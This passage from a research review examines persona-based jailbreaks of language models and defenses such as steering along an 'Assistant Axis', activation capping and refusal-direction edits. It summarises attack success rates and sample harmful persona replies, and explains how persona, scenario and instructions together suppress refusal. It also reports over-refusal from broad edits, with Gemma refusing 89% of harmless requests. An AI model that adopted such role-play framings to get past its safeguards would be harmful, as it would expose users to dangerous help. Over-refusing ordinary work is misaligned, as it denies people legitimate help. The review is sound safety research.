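For the second test, Lu and colleagues took 1,100 pairs of a persona prompt and a harmful question, covering 44 categories of harm, from the 2023 collection by Shah and colleagues. Without steering, these attacks succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, compared with a few percent for the questions alone. A judge model scored the replies, and a human who checked 200 of them agreed with the judge 91.6% of the time.

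Steering toward the assistant persona significantly reduced harmful answers, yet refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. Most of the time, the model still engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer. In one example, Llama was playing a violent environmental extremist and was asked about tactics for disrupting businesses. It recommended sabotage without steering, but suggested organizing boycotts and reporting environmental concerns to regulators when steered.

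In a reply like this, the model returns to the assistant's values without saying so. The reply fits none of the four responses to the novelist's smuggler, because the model neither plays the character in full, nor refuses, nor does harm. A study that counts only explicit refusals, as *Persistent Personas?* did, would record the boycott answer as a safety failure.

These redirections are also uneven in the published examples. Some keep part of the role. Gemma, playing a student who cheats, still spoke as a student but recommended tutors and better time management, and Llama's dogmatic scientist described a research project with a much more respectable design. In others, the model seems to lose track of the conversation. When Qwen played a hacker and the user asked about avoiding detection, it recommended security software, strong passwords and a talk with the IT department. Some redirections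 are only partly safe. Gemma, under a persona that encouraged self-harm as protest, still wrote that change sometimes calls for drastic measures before it pointed to sources of support.

A muddled answer about passwords is as safe as a refusal, but it may be worse for the user, because a refusal at least makes clear that the model will not help. For example, a novelist whose smuggler character starts giving sound business advice has to work out what happened.

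### Moving away adds little harm

Steering away from the assistant persona made the jailbreaks only slightly more successful, and at high strengths the text began to lose coherence. If leaving the persona were dangerous in itself, success should have risen much more. The model with the 88.5% rate had little room for an increase because the persona prompts already succeeded so often. But the model with the lowest rate was still giving safe answers to about a third of the prompts, so its rate could have risen further.

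In the later paper *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) steered Qwen 3 32B under a single well-known persona jailbreak, translated into nine languages and combined with 315 harmful requests in each. Without steering, the model gave clear and useful harmful help 51.1% of the time. Steering toward the assistant lowered this to 22.9%, while steering away raised it to only 57.7%. The steering toward the assistant was stronger (0.75 against 0.50 on their scale), but even per unit of strength it changed the rate nearly three times as much. Lack of room for the rate to rise is a poor explanation for the smaller effect of steering away, because almost half of the requests failed without steering.

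The definition of the axis suggests why. The prompt has already supplied a harmful persona before steering begins, so a push toward the average of all roles adds nothing especially harmful and might even dilute that persona with harmless ones. However, both experiments steered away from the assistant only when the prompt included a persona built to do harm, so they don't show how a model steered this way would answer a harmful question asked without any persona.

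Lu and colleagues' second-turn test comes closest to an answer. They opened each conversation by assigning one of 275 roles and asking an unrelated question, then asked a harmful question that did nothing to reinforce the role. Ten opening questions per role gave 2,750 openings, and they paired each opening with 440 harmful questions. Harmful answers tended to be more common when the first reply was further from the assistant persona, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Squaring these correlations shows that 15% to 27% of the variation in harm is associated with distance.

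Much of the rest must depend on which character the model is playing, since the demon did more harm than the angel at about the same distance from the assistant. Closeness to the assistant is therefore a fairly reliable sign of safety, but when the model is far from it, safety depends on the character. Qin and colleagues' results with heroes and villains are consistent with this.

This complicates a defense built on the axis, because a rule based only on distance will treat the angel and demon personas alike.

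### The pull back during a conversation

The axis can also measure a model's persona without steering it. Lu and colleagues had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns and recorded where each reply fell on the axis. The tested models mostly stayed near the assistant persona when helping with coding and writing, but drifted away when the user confided emotional distress or pressed them about their own consciousness.

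The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply would fall, but only about 10% of the change from one reply to the next. So a model's position seems to depend more on what the user has just asked for than on its previous position. Requests that sound like work for an assistant may therefore bring out the assistant persona, which could be why *Persistent Personas?* found that models in task conversations gave explanations like those they give with no persona.

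In one jailbreak conversation, Qwen moved back toward the assistant persona. The user began by telling Qwen to be an information broker who helps with insider trading, and its replies fell far from the assistant persona. Questions about the broker's background moved them further away. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, including how a hobby investor should do research, and after enough of these the replies returned to the assistant's normal range. Qwen had consistently answered unethical questions before this, but when the user now asked about getting a fake passport, it refused in half of the reruns.

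The model returned to the assistant persona without being steered, and the return was visible in both its activations and its behavior. However, this protection worked half the time, and only after several turns of harmful help. The result also comes from one conversation with one model.

In the same measurements, requests for a particular authorial voice were among the messages that moved the models away from the assistant persona. This is a problem for fiction, because a writer who wants rougher, more ironic prose pushes a model in the same direction along the axis as someone who wants help with a crime.

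Even coding may be less stable than these conversations suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organizations in long sessions as coding agents and found that many drifted in tone and in how they described themselves. The sessions were much longer than 15 turns, which may explain the difference. A single reminder of the intended persona largely restored the assistant's tone. Such a reminder is a simple way to strengthen a model's anchoring and needs no access to the activations, but *ContextEcho* measured its effect on tone and did not test it against persona-based jailbreaks.

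### Activation capping

Ordinary steering pushes on every token, whether or not the model has left the assistant persona. Anthropic gives the risk to the model's other abilities as the reason for developing a lighter method, activation capping, which acts only when a model's position on the Assistant Axis falls below a set minimum. The rule is

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of the activation onto the axis, meaning how far it reaches in the assistant's direction, and τ is the minimum. (Despite the name, the method sets a floor.)

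Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. If a token's projection is 2, the smaller of 2 − 5 and 0 is −3, so the rule adds 3v and the projection becomes 5. If the projection is 7, the smaller of 7 − 5 and 0 is 0, and nothing changes. The length of v matters because if it were 2, adding 3v would raise the projection by 12, well past the floor of 5.

The rule changes only the component along v at the layer where it acts. It leaves alone whatever the model encodes there in other directions, such as the smuggler's name, his century or his quarrel with the customs officers. So in principle, a model could keep many of a character's details while the assistant's influence returns.

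Lu and colleagues capped bands of neighboring layers at different depths, because capping one layer had too little effect. They tried four floors, set at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections of 912,000 recorded answers, some by the default assistant and the rest by the model in other characters. The 25th percentile gave the best trade-off between safety and ability. The best bands were layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. They report no capping results for Gemma.

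With these settings, the rate of harmful answers to the 1,100 jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, according to the paper, or roughly 50%, according to Anthropic's summary. Neither explains the difference, which could simply come from rounding down across two models. It is safe to say that the rate fell by between 50% and 60%. The ICML abstract by Lu and colleagues says that the method can stabilize behavior under persona-based jailbreaks but gives no number.

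Both figures are relative reductions, and the starting rates were high. A model that had answered 65.3% of the jailbreaks harmfully would still answer 26% of them harmfully after a 60% cut, or 33% after a 50% cut. For a model that started at 88.5%, the remaining rates would be 35% and 44%. Even with capping, a model would therefore answer harmfully several times more often under a hostile persona than as the plain assistant, which answered at most 4.5% of the bare questions harmfully.

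The reduction may also be somewhat overstated, because Lu and colleagues compared many combinations of floor and layers on these jailbreaks, picked the best trade-off, and reported the result from that same comparison. The chosen setting also did well when they tried it on individual conversations. The capped Qwen redirected or refused the harmful requests to the information broker. In another conversation, an uncapped Llama became a lonely user's devoted companion and later encouraged talk of suicide, while the capped model recognized the distress and suggested contact with other people. These cases show that the method can work outside the test set, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

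All the models in the study are dense and answered without written reasoning, which the researchers switched off in Qwen. This limits the comparison with Qin and colleagues' villain experiments, in which the same model often wrote out an argument that loyalty to the character required it to comply. It is not known whether a floor on the axis would stop a model from reaching that conclusion or only change how it phrases the answer afterwards. Lu and colleagues also note that none of their models was a frontier model.

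### One assistant per language

Yoo and colleagues re-extracted the axis in 31 languages. In English, 30 roles and 50 questions were enough to recover the published axis for Qwen 3 32B almost exactly, with a cosine similarity of 0.964. The axes from two of their independent runs had a similarity of 0.969 to each other, so the direction is not an artifact of the original list of roles.

In the other 30 languages, the similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili and tended to be lower for languages with less text on the web. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B showed the same trend, though it was weaker in Llama.

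Chinese is an exception, with a similarity of only 0.62 even though Chinese text is plentiful online and Qwen's developer is a Chinese company. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the model's assistant persona may include an element of rule-following in Chinese that it lacks in English, since Qwen models decline politically sensitive questions in Chinese or answer them falsely. If they are right, "returning to the assistant" brings back a somewhat different character depending on the language of the conversation.

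Using each language's own axis instead of the English one made little difference to steering compared with the 28-point drop from steering at all. When the researchers steered away from the assistant, each language's own axis produced 2.1 percentage points more harmful help than the English one. When they steered strongly toward the assistant, the two worked about equally well.

Language matters more for capping, because the floor has to be in the right place. Yoo and colleagues compared the plain assistant's position in each language with a floor set from English data. The assistant was above the floor in English but below it in all 30 other languages, and furthest below in the languages with the least text. Capping would therefore correct the model even when a Swahili speaker asked an innocent question about cooking, although it is supposed to correct only a model that has left its persona.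 The researchers did not run the capped model in these languages, so the effect on its answers is unknown.

They read the low positions as a sign that the assistant in such languages is already closer to role-playing and so needs less of a push to leave its persona. But in their results, Qwen fully played its assigned roles in 82.4% of answers in the languages with the most text and in only 37.9% of answers in those with the least. If it were closer to role-playing in Swahili, one might expect it to take on roles more easily there. In other languages, positions on the English axis may partly reflect the language itself.

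### What a floor does to a harmless character

Lu and colleagues checked capping for side effects with four tests: IFEval for following instructions, MMLU Pro for knowledge, GSM8K for arithmetic word problems, and EQ-Bench for emotional intelligence. At the chosen settings, the models' performance did not drop overall, and some settings improved scores slightly. EQ-Bench was a sensible addition because a more businesslike model might well be worse at reading feelings. But none of the four tests measures how well a model stays in character, the ability most likely to suffer when a model is held closer to the assistant persona.

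Capping probably does some damage to role-play. The floor is close to the average position of the assistant's own replies, so a character far from the assistant will be below it for most of what he says, and capping will keep raising him to where the assistant usually is. Anthropic's description of the method as leaving most behavior untouched is fair for ordinary assistant work, but capping would change much of what a pirate says. It would also affect an angel as much as a demon, although there is less reason to restrain the angel.

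However, the capped Qwen still accepted the role of information broker and changed its answers to the harmful requests. If that held generally, capping would be close to what the novelist needs, since the smuggler would keep his name and trade and lose only his willingness to give working instructions. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Are My Names* that assigned personas in smaller models retain a core of features associated with the assistant, so some presence of the assistant is normal in role-play and need not spoil it. But the broker was asked mostly for information, and a character who keeps his job title but gives ethical advice when he should be giving criminal advice no longer has his original values. In Lai and colleagues' terms, capping might preserve surface fidelity without preserving deep fidelity.

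The closest measurement for a harmless role comes from steering a model away from the assistant persona. Developers often test a chatbot by having another model play the user, and these simulated users tend to behave too much like assistants. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) steered them along a direction for the user's role, which pointed away from assistant-like traits such as being helpful and explanatory. Moderate steering made the simulated users more realistic, including in how readily they gave up on a conversation. At the stronger setting, the share who gave up rose from 48% to 67%, but they now gave up too readily and were less accurate than the unsteered model about exactly when to leave.

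That result supports the complaint of role-play researchers, because the assistant persona was making the model worse at playing a harmless character, and weakening the persona helped. Like the example of Gemma's talking gavel, it also shows that a model can move too far from the assistant to play an ordinary person well. It does not show how much strengthening the persona would harm role-play. Researchers could test this by having a model play harmless villains, such as those of Yi and colleagues, and scoring the same characters with and without capping. Adding a harmful request to each scene would show how much safety capping provides in exchange for the lost fidelity.

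## Studies of mechanism: whether identity or refusal does the protecting

Steering a model toward its assistant persona makes its answers safer, but this alone doesn't show why they were unsafe before. Suppose a model playing the novelist's smuggler starts giving working instructions for a crime. It may have stopped treating itself as the assistant, it may no longer recognize that the request is harmful, or it may recognize the harm but answer anyway because that recognition no longer leads to a refusal.

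The right repair depends on which of these has happened. If the assistant's identity has failed, developers have to anchor the model more firmly, which makes the novelist's characters flatter. If the link between recognition and refusal has failed, they could in principle repair the link without changing how the model plays the smuggler. The reasoning traces that Qin and colleagues collected suggested that models often recognize the harm, but a trace is text the model wrote and may not reflect its internal processing. In 2026, several groups examined model activations instead.

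### The harm signal at the request and at the answer

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B on harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. They placed each request inside four role-play prompts, each with a persona, a scenario and instructions. The models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the plain requests, depending on the model and the collection, but between 0% and 10.4% on average inside the role-play prompts.

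To see what had changed, the researchers wrote a harmless twin for every harmful request, with the same topic, grammatical form and type of output. They then subtracted the average activations for the harmless twins from the average for the harmful requests. The result is a contrast, a direction that marks the difference between harmful and harmless content. With r as the contrast for plain requests and δ as the contrast inside a role-play prompt, their score is

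score = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

which gives the share of the original contrast that survives. If r has length 4 and δ reaches 3 in the same direction, the score is 12/16 = 0.75. A score of 1 means that the difference is as strong as it was without the role-play, and 0 means that nothing is left of it in that direction.

They computed the score at two places. The first is the words of the request, where it measures how well the model's activations still separate harmful from harmless requests. They call this harmfulness retention. The second is the formatting markers the model reads last before it answers. They call the score there refusal transfer, because it measures how much of the separation is left when the answer begins.

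For AdvBench requests that the models refused when asked plainly but not inside the role-play, the first score was 0.75–0.80 in the late layers and the second was only 0.09–0.14. For requests that the models refused both ways, the second score was higher, at 0.26–0.30. The pattern was the same on HarmBench. These figures come from three models, because Qwen3 14B had no requests that it refused both ways.

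The first score was about the same whether the refusal survived (0.74–0.83) or not. So the strength of the harm signal at the request does not seem to separate refusals from answers, while its strength at the start of the answer does. Chowdhury and colleagues call the weakening of the signal between these two points "safety-relay attenuation". Qwen3 14B still refused only 0.5% of the AdvBench requests when it could reason before answering, which is consistent with the traces in which models noted the harm and then complied.

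Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the first score is strong partly because these models process text from left to right, so instructions that come after the request cannot change the activations over the request itself. The persona and much of the scenario come before the request and could have blurred the signal, but apparently they did so only a little. The weak second score also has a possible explanation that has little to do with safety. When a prompt requires the same elaborate document for a harmful request and its harmless twin, the model's state just before writing may be similar in both cases.

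An intervention shows that a model's state just before it answers affects whether it refuses. Chowdhury and colleagues left the prompt unchanged and added the missing part of the contrast back at the markers before the answer. On AdvBench, the best settings restored refusal for 71% to 100% of the affected requests in Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, depending on the role-play prompt. In Qwen3, the intervention worked almost completely for two prompts but raised refusals by only 0.2 points for another. The percentages are probably too high, because the researchers built and tested the intervention on the same requests and then picked the strongest results. Still, it can evidently make a model refuse when it was about to give harmful help.

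### Persona, scenario and instructions

To measure how much the assigned persona contributes to harmful compliance, Chowdhury and colleagues tested all eight combinations of persona, scenario and instructions on 457 requests. Adding the persona to a prompt that already had the other two parts raised harmful compliance by 12.4 percentage points on average. Adding the scenario to the instructions raised it by 38.4 points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7.

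These figures measure what the persona adds after the other parts have already provided most of the protection, which makes it look like the least important part. The averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 show how much the order in which the parts are added matters.

| Parts added to the request | Harmful compliance (%) | Refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 78.0 |
| Persona | 17.7 | 73.3 |
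| Scenario | 19.3 | 64.0 |
| Instructions | 26.4 | 64.6 |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5 | 23.6 |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9 | 40.3 |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8 | 23.7 |
| All three | 80.2 | 4.4 |

A persona adds about 4 points to a bare request but 31 points to a request with a scenario. When each part's effect is averaged over the six possible orders of adding the parts, the instructions account for about 27 of the 66 points between the first row and the last, the scenario for 24, and the persona for 15. The persona's share is still the smallest, but it is nearly a quarter of the total.

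Even the sign of the persona's effect depends on the accuracy of the judge models, which marked 16% of all replies as uncertain. If every ambiguous label were wrong in the same direction, the persona's 12.4-point effect could be as low as −26.5 or as high as +46.3, while the effects of the scenario and the instructions would stay positive. Errors that consistent are very unlikely, so the persona probably adds some harm.

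More importantly, every persona in this study was a respectable professional, such as an analyst or a military officer, and a professional persona raised harmful answers by only about 4 points. When Qin and colleagues assigned Qwen3-32b a villain persona without a scene, harmful answers rose by 32 points. The models and requests differ, so the two numbers are only roughly comparable. But a small effect for an analyst does not imply a small effect for the Joker, whose values favor complying with harmful requests.

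### A missing reminder of the assistant

The comparison that found the large drop in refusals has a flaw that is directly relevant to anchoring. For Llama and the two Qwen models, the plain requests came with a system message (text that a developer places before the conversation) reading "You are a helpful assistant," but the role-play prompts did not. Adding the role therefore also meant removing a reminder of the assistant persona, and either change could have lowered refusals.

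The missing sentence cannot be the whole explanation. Gemma's chat format does not accept system messages, so neither version had one, yet its refusals on AdvBench fell from 52.7% to 4.2%. Its two scores were also typical, at 0.80 over the request and 0.11 at the start of the answer. The comparison of prompt parts also avoids the problem, because Chowdhury and colleagues used the same system message in all eight combinations.

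We don't know how much the reminder contributed in the other three models. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that telling a model to be a helpful assistant changed little, but they measured knowledge and social bias, and a sentence that has little effect on those might still help a model refuse. Rerunning the role-play prompts with the reminder restored would have tested anchoring directly and with little effort.

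### The cost of restoring refusal

A repaired link would be the ideal defense if it did not affect harmless requests. Chowdhury and colleagues checked this with a second kind of edit, which shifts the activations just before the answer toward the average they have when one part of the prompt is absent. In prompts without a persona, using this edit to undo the scenario lowered harmful compliance by 13.2 to 71.7 points, depending on the model. Undoing the persona in the full prompt lowered it by 16.1 points in Gemma, 3.7 in Llama and not at all in either Qwen model, though there was also less of an effect to undo.

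The scenario edit also made models refuse the matched harmless requests more often, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. Gemma's refusal rate on these requests rose from about 1% to 89%, so a novelist using the edited model would get a stock refusal to almost everything. The edit made the models refuse again but did not restore their ability to tell which requests to refuse.

Some of those refusals may have been improvements, because the role-play prompts had already spoiled many of the answers to the harmless twins. The judge had marked 32% of Gemma's original replies to them as harmful, although Chowdhury and colleagues can't say whether those replies contained dangerous content or the judge was wrong. With one of the prompts, the edit raised the share of useful replies from 9% to about 44%, because many of the refusals came with a safe alternative.

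A narrower edit to Llama had a much better trade-off, reducing harmful compliance by 56.2 points while increasing refusals of harmless requests by only 0.4 points. The researchers replaced the output of three attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier text, with the output recorded when the scenario was absent. They tested one model with one role-play prompt, and only 14% of the harmless requests had received a useful answer before the edit, so the result is little evidence about good role-play. It does suggest that much of the side effects in the earlier test came from how broad that edit was.

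### Suppressing the role and amplifying refusal

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) separated a refusal direction from a persona direction inside the model, whereas Chowdhury and colleagues separated the parts of the prompt. The refusal direction is the average difference between activations for harmful and harmless prompts. The persona direction is what a role-play prompt adds to the activations for a harmful request. Bosco and Srinivasan could amplify the refusal direction, suppress the persona direction, or do both.

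Their main test used Falcon-Mamba 7B, which carries forward a running summary of the text instead of using attention to retrieve earlier parts of it, as most chat models do. They also tested the combined intervention on Mistral 7B, a conventional model, against the same kind of role-play attack and a stronger persona-based jailbreak. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

| Test | No intervention | Persona suppressed | Refusal amplified | Both |
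|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba, role-play | 81.5 | 79.5 | 38.0 | 17.5 |
| Mistral, role-play | 86.0 | not given | not given | 51.0 |
| Mistral, stronger persona attack | 97.0 | 96.0 | 77.0 | 5.0 |

Suppressing the persona did almost nothing by itself, but once refusal was stronger, suppressing it removed another 20.5 points in Falcon-Mamba and 72 points in the last test. The role seems to work mainly by blocking refusal, so removing it helps little when refusal is weak. This supports part of the Assistant Axis account, since being in character weakens the model's protection. The result for ordinary role-play on Mistral is much weaker, and the 5.0% figure comes from a single run.

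This result need not conflict with the steering experiments of Lu and colleagues, who reduced harmful answers by moving models toward the assistant, without a separate push toward refusal. Bosco and Srinivasan subtracted what the prompt had added, which left the model less in character but no more careful. Lu and colleagues instead added what distinguishes the assistant from other characters, which apparently includes a habit of redirecting the user toward something harmless. The persona direction also covers more than the persona, because it includes everything in the role-play prompt, such as any scenario and instructions.

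Amplifying refusal at several layers, without intervening on the persona, still left 30.0% of Falcon-Mamba's replies harmful. Of 200 replies, 169 opened with a disclaimer, up from 13 without the intervention, but some of them then returned to character and gave the requested help. A count of explicit refusals based only on the opening words would have recorded many of these replies as safe.

Bosco and Srinivasan do not present the combined intervention as a general defense. They had to calibrate it for each model, and it failed on two other designs, RWKV and Zamba2. In their main setup, the steering starts only after a detector flags a prompt as harmful, and they found that it did no better than sending a fixed refusal to every flagged prompt.

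Before the researchers trained the detector on harmless requests inside jailbreak prompts, it flagged 78% of such requests in Falcon-Mamba because it had learned to react to the surrounding jailbreak prompt. Training on those examples reduced the figure to zero. A defense trained without harmless role-play may similarly treat role-play itself as dangerous, which would be a problem for the novelist.

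### The assistant inside played characters

If dropping a role does not bring back the assistant, how much of the assistant was present during the role? Danilov and colleagues studied this in Gemma 3 4B with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into features, many of which correspond to something a person can recognize. They had the model reply to emotional messages as itself and as a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. They also had it write short stories whose characters expressed the same emotions.

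Features for the assistant's habits, such as comforting the user or offering more help, were active in about 82% of the assistant's replies and 57% of the played characters' replies. They were active at most 2.2% of the time in the stories. One feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of the replies from every played character, including the dog. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same contrast between played and written characters.

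This supports the view that role-play moves a model some distance from the assistant persona without replacing it. It also helps explain why models so often return to that persona, since much of it remains during role-play. The difference between staying in character and lapsing may often be how strongly the assistant's features show.

Danilov and colleagues found that strengthening any one of three features in an early layer made the model stop speaking as a character and start commenting on the part as the assistant, even after it had already replied in character. This worked only if they applied the steering to at least some of the user's next message. The model may therefore choose between the character and the assistant while it reads the user's message, which would fit Lu and colleagues' finding that the latest message largely determines a reply's position on the Assistant Axis.

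Danilov and colleagues also suppressed 92 features that make prose more vivid and literary, and for 11 of them the model went back to the assistant's manner or its commentary. Two features in particular were active in nearly all role-play but rarely in ordinary assistant replies, and the researchers interpret them as part of an "Immersive Simulation Mode". So a model may lapse into the assistant because the assistant's features have grown stronger or because its immersion in the scene has weakened. A single measure of distance from the assistant would not distinguish these two causes.

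The study doesn't show that played characters keep the assistant's caution, because it didn't test harmful requests. The features it found concern warmth, helpfulness and being an AI, as might be expected from emotional conversations. A smuggler character with the assistant's eagerness to help but not its judgment about what to help with would be the worst combination. The only hint about safety comes from a small follow-up with Llama. Emotional conversations raised an immersion feature to the level of role-play by about the fourth turn, but in 3 of the 12 conversations the model still kept repeating safety refusals.

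The gap between played and written characters matters in practice for the novelist, who could ask the model to be the smuggler or to write a scene about him. The characters in a written scene lack the assistant's features, but those features matter less in a story, where a character has no user to comfort. The assistant can also still refuse to write it, so the missing features don't necessarily mean the scene has less protection.

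### Refusal and the Assistant Axis

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) compared the direction for refusal with the Assistant Axis in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B and found them almost unrelated, with cosine similarities of −0.118 and −0.060. The two should be similar if refusing were simply one aspect of being the assistant. At the layer examined, steering a model toward the assistant would add almost nothing in the direction of refusal. That fits an otherwise puzzling result from Lu and colleagues, whose steering made answers much safer but barely increased refusals, so the assistant's good conduct evidently consists of more than refusing.

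Zhong and Li found that the persona and refusal directions, though unrelated at one layer, still affect each other in later layers. They steered Llama into a compliant persona that rarely refused, then removed that persona's direction from the late layers. The refusal rate rose to 96.8%, compared with 97.4% in the untouched model. Removing a random direction instead left it at 1.6%. They conclude that the model still computes a refusal under such a persona, and that the persona controls whether the model expresses it.

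The 96.8% figure is inflated because they removed the direction at the same layer where they had added it, which more or less undoes the addition. The fairer figure is 85.9%, from removing it two layers later, where they also tested the random direction. That is still a large recovery. Like Chowdhury and colleagues' repairs, it suggests that a model in a hostile role keeps most of what it needs to refuse.

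Zhong and Li's compliant persona is a willingness to answer anything, without a particular character. It leaned very slightly toward the assistant on the Assistant Axis (cosine similarities of 0.100 and 0.127). A model can apparently become far too willing to help while remaining the assistant.

This limits what activation capping can be expected to do, since a floor on the axis affects only models that have moved away from the assistant. Lu and colleagues found that reviewer and consultant personas sit close to the assistant end of the axis, and Chowdhury and colleagues' analyst personas are similar. With a scenario and instructions added, the analyst personas still drew harmful answers about 80% of the time. Nobody has measured where such prompts put a model on the axis. If they leave it above the floor, capping would change nothing, and the model would give the harmful answer in the sober,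 well-organized style of an ordinary assistant reply.

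## Role-play benchmarks: what the pull costs in faithful character play

If a novelist has a model play a smuggler and never asks for anything dangerous, returning to the assistant persona adds no safety and may make the model play the character less well. Role-play benchmarks give some idea of how much less well. Researchers give many models the same characters and score how well each one plays them, usually in scenes where nobody asks for dangerous help.

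### Fidelity at four moral levels

Yi and colleagues built Moral RolePlay, a benchmark of 800 characters from 325 fictional scenes, with 200 characters at each of four moral levels. Qin and colleagues later adopted the same levels. Each of 18 models played the characters from a written profile and a scene. Average fidelity was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed-but-good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains.

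To get a feel for the scale, take a character who speaks four times and slips twice, once with severity 3 and once with severity 1. The deductions add up to D = 4, the largest is Dₘ = 3, and T = 4, so

S = 5 − 0.5 × 4 − 0.1 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 = 3.3.

That is slightly better than the average paragon. Another lapse of severity 1 would lower the score by 0.5, so the 0.59-point gap between paragons and villains amounts to little more than one extra minor lapse per character. The averages could still include a few terrible performances among many decent ones.

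Nearly three-quarters of the fall comes between flawed-but-good characters and egoists, where Qin and colleagues also found the biggest jump in harmful answers. The two experiments used different prompts and models, but together they suggest that models playing selfish characters act the part less well and also give more harmful help, so whatever worsens the acting evidently does not restore the assistant's refusals.

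Yi and colleagues blame safety training for models' difficulty playing villains, and cite the Claude models as evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were near the top of a general chatbot ranking but came 10th and 16th out of 18 at playing villains, where GLM-4.6 came first with a score of 2.96. This is weak evidence about the cause, because the two models below Opus 4.1 were DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max, which Yi and colleagues do not single out for strict safety training. Models from different companies also differ in too many ways for a ranking to isolate the effect of safety training.

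### Villains who shout

Some of the lost fidelity has little to do with the assistant persona. In the original story, Maeve, the scheming fairy queen who lost points for snarling, tries to seduce a paranoid king, Erawan, to get into his tower. Claude Opus 4.1 turned the scene into a shouting match. Yi and colleagues report that models commonly fail this way, replacing manipulation with open aggression.

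The judge model took 16 points off the scene. Seven were for Maeve's snarling and Erawan's physical aggression, neither of which resembles a helpful assistant. The other nine were for Maeve offering the location of a key in exchange for almost nothing and Erawan revealing family secrets to a visitor he ought to suspect. These disclosures look a little like the assistant, which tends to share what it knows with whoever is asking. One scene can therefore contain both kinds of failure, and the fidelity score adds them together. Yi and colleagues do not count how often each occurs, so it is unclear how much of the 0.59-point gap is due to reassertion.

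### Before and after preference training

A better way to find the cause is to compare two versions of the same model. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) does this with OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers released it at several stages of training. The earlier version had learned to follow instructions from examples. The next version had also gone through preference training, in which developers use pairs of replies to train a model toward the one that people or other models prefer.

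Both versions of the model played moral and immoral characters in scenes with several speakers. Preference training widened the gap in overall score between the two groups from 4.53 to 7.63 points. The fidelity part of the score, which measures how closely the model keeps to the character, rose slightly for moral characters, from 15.88 to 16.67, but fell by about half for immoral ones, from 13.44 to 7.01.

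This is the strongest evidence that training a model toward the assistant persona itself harms the portrayal of villains. The cause of the gap that existed before this training is less clear. Jun and colleagues suggest that conflict and manipulation may be harder to write. But the earlier version had already learned from examples of instruction-following, so its gap may partly reflect assistant training too.

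The same researchers tested which parts of a character models portray least faithfully, using 211 characters and five models. Scores hardly depended on whether a character was famous or newly invented, or whether the profile was a list or a narrative. Immoral characters consistently scored lower, and the decline was steepest when the immorality lay in the character's goals and moral outlook. Personality traits such as extraversion held up fairly well. A model can evidently keep a villain's temperament while losing his goals, as one would expect if the assistant's values return more readily than its voice.

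Jun and colleagues also rewrote profiles to reverse a character's morality. Turning moral characters immoral lowered two models' scores by about 20 and 22 points, but the opposite change raised them by only 2 to 3. This asymmetry suggests that the rewriting itself may have lowered scores, perhaps by pairing a cruel character with a kind one's history. Reversing only the motives or moral outlook still produced roughly half of the effect.

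### Choosing between the role and ordinary ethics

If a role-playing model loses values, dilemmas should show the loss more directly than dialogue. Lai and colleagues wrote 23,871 dilemmas for RoleCDE, with an easy, a medium and a hard version for each of 7,957 roles and situations. A judge model sorts each choice and its explanation into one of four types, based on which side the role-playing model took and whether it seriously weighed the other.

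The table gives the share of each type, in percent, for four of the 17 models.

| Model | Role, at once | Role, after weighing | Ethics, after weighing | Ethics, at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 29.0 | 29.5 | 26.8 | 14.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 37.2 | 19.3 | 23.7 | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.4 | 3.5 | 28.6 | 48.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.2 | 3.4 | 68.6 | 18.7 |

The share of role-consistent choices is the sum of the two role columns. Kimi K2 sided with the role in 56.5% of the dilemmas (0.3720 + 0.1927), while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 12.6%, the lowest share of all. The published figure for GPT-5.1, 24.6%, is less reliable because its four shares add up to only 84.6%, and Lai and colleagues do not explain the missing 15.4%. Counting only the answers included in the four shares would raise its score to 29.1%.

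Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely ignored the role. In more than two-thirds of the dilemmas, it considered what the character stood to gain but still chose the ethical option. A character who feels temptation and resists it might be useful in a novel, but not if every character does the same. DeepSeek-V3.2 also mostly chose the ethical option, but nearly half the time it did so without considering the role much.

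Making the dilemmas harder barely changed the results, which Lai and colleagues take as a sign that models follow a fixed habit rather than adjust to each case. They may be right, but the scores also depend on what they counted as faithful to the role. In one of their examples, the character is a community leader who connects her neighbors and reports local problems, but her assigned value is to put personal gain above the community. An untrained model kept the neighborhood together and refused to favor an influential resident, and the judge counted this as siding against the role. Anyone who had read only her description would probably say the model had played her well.

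The annotators had instructions to reject dilemmas that contradicted a role's profile, so examples like this one may be rare. Still, for 32% of the role and situation pairs, at least one of the four annotators thought the conflict between the two values was less than significant, and a group leader had to decide. RoleCDE is convincing evidence that models differ in how readily they will act selfishly when a role calls for it, but weaker evidence about how faithfully they play roles.

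### Replaying a story without the persona

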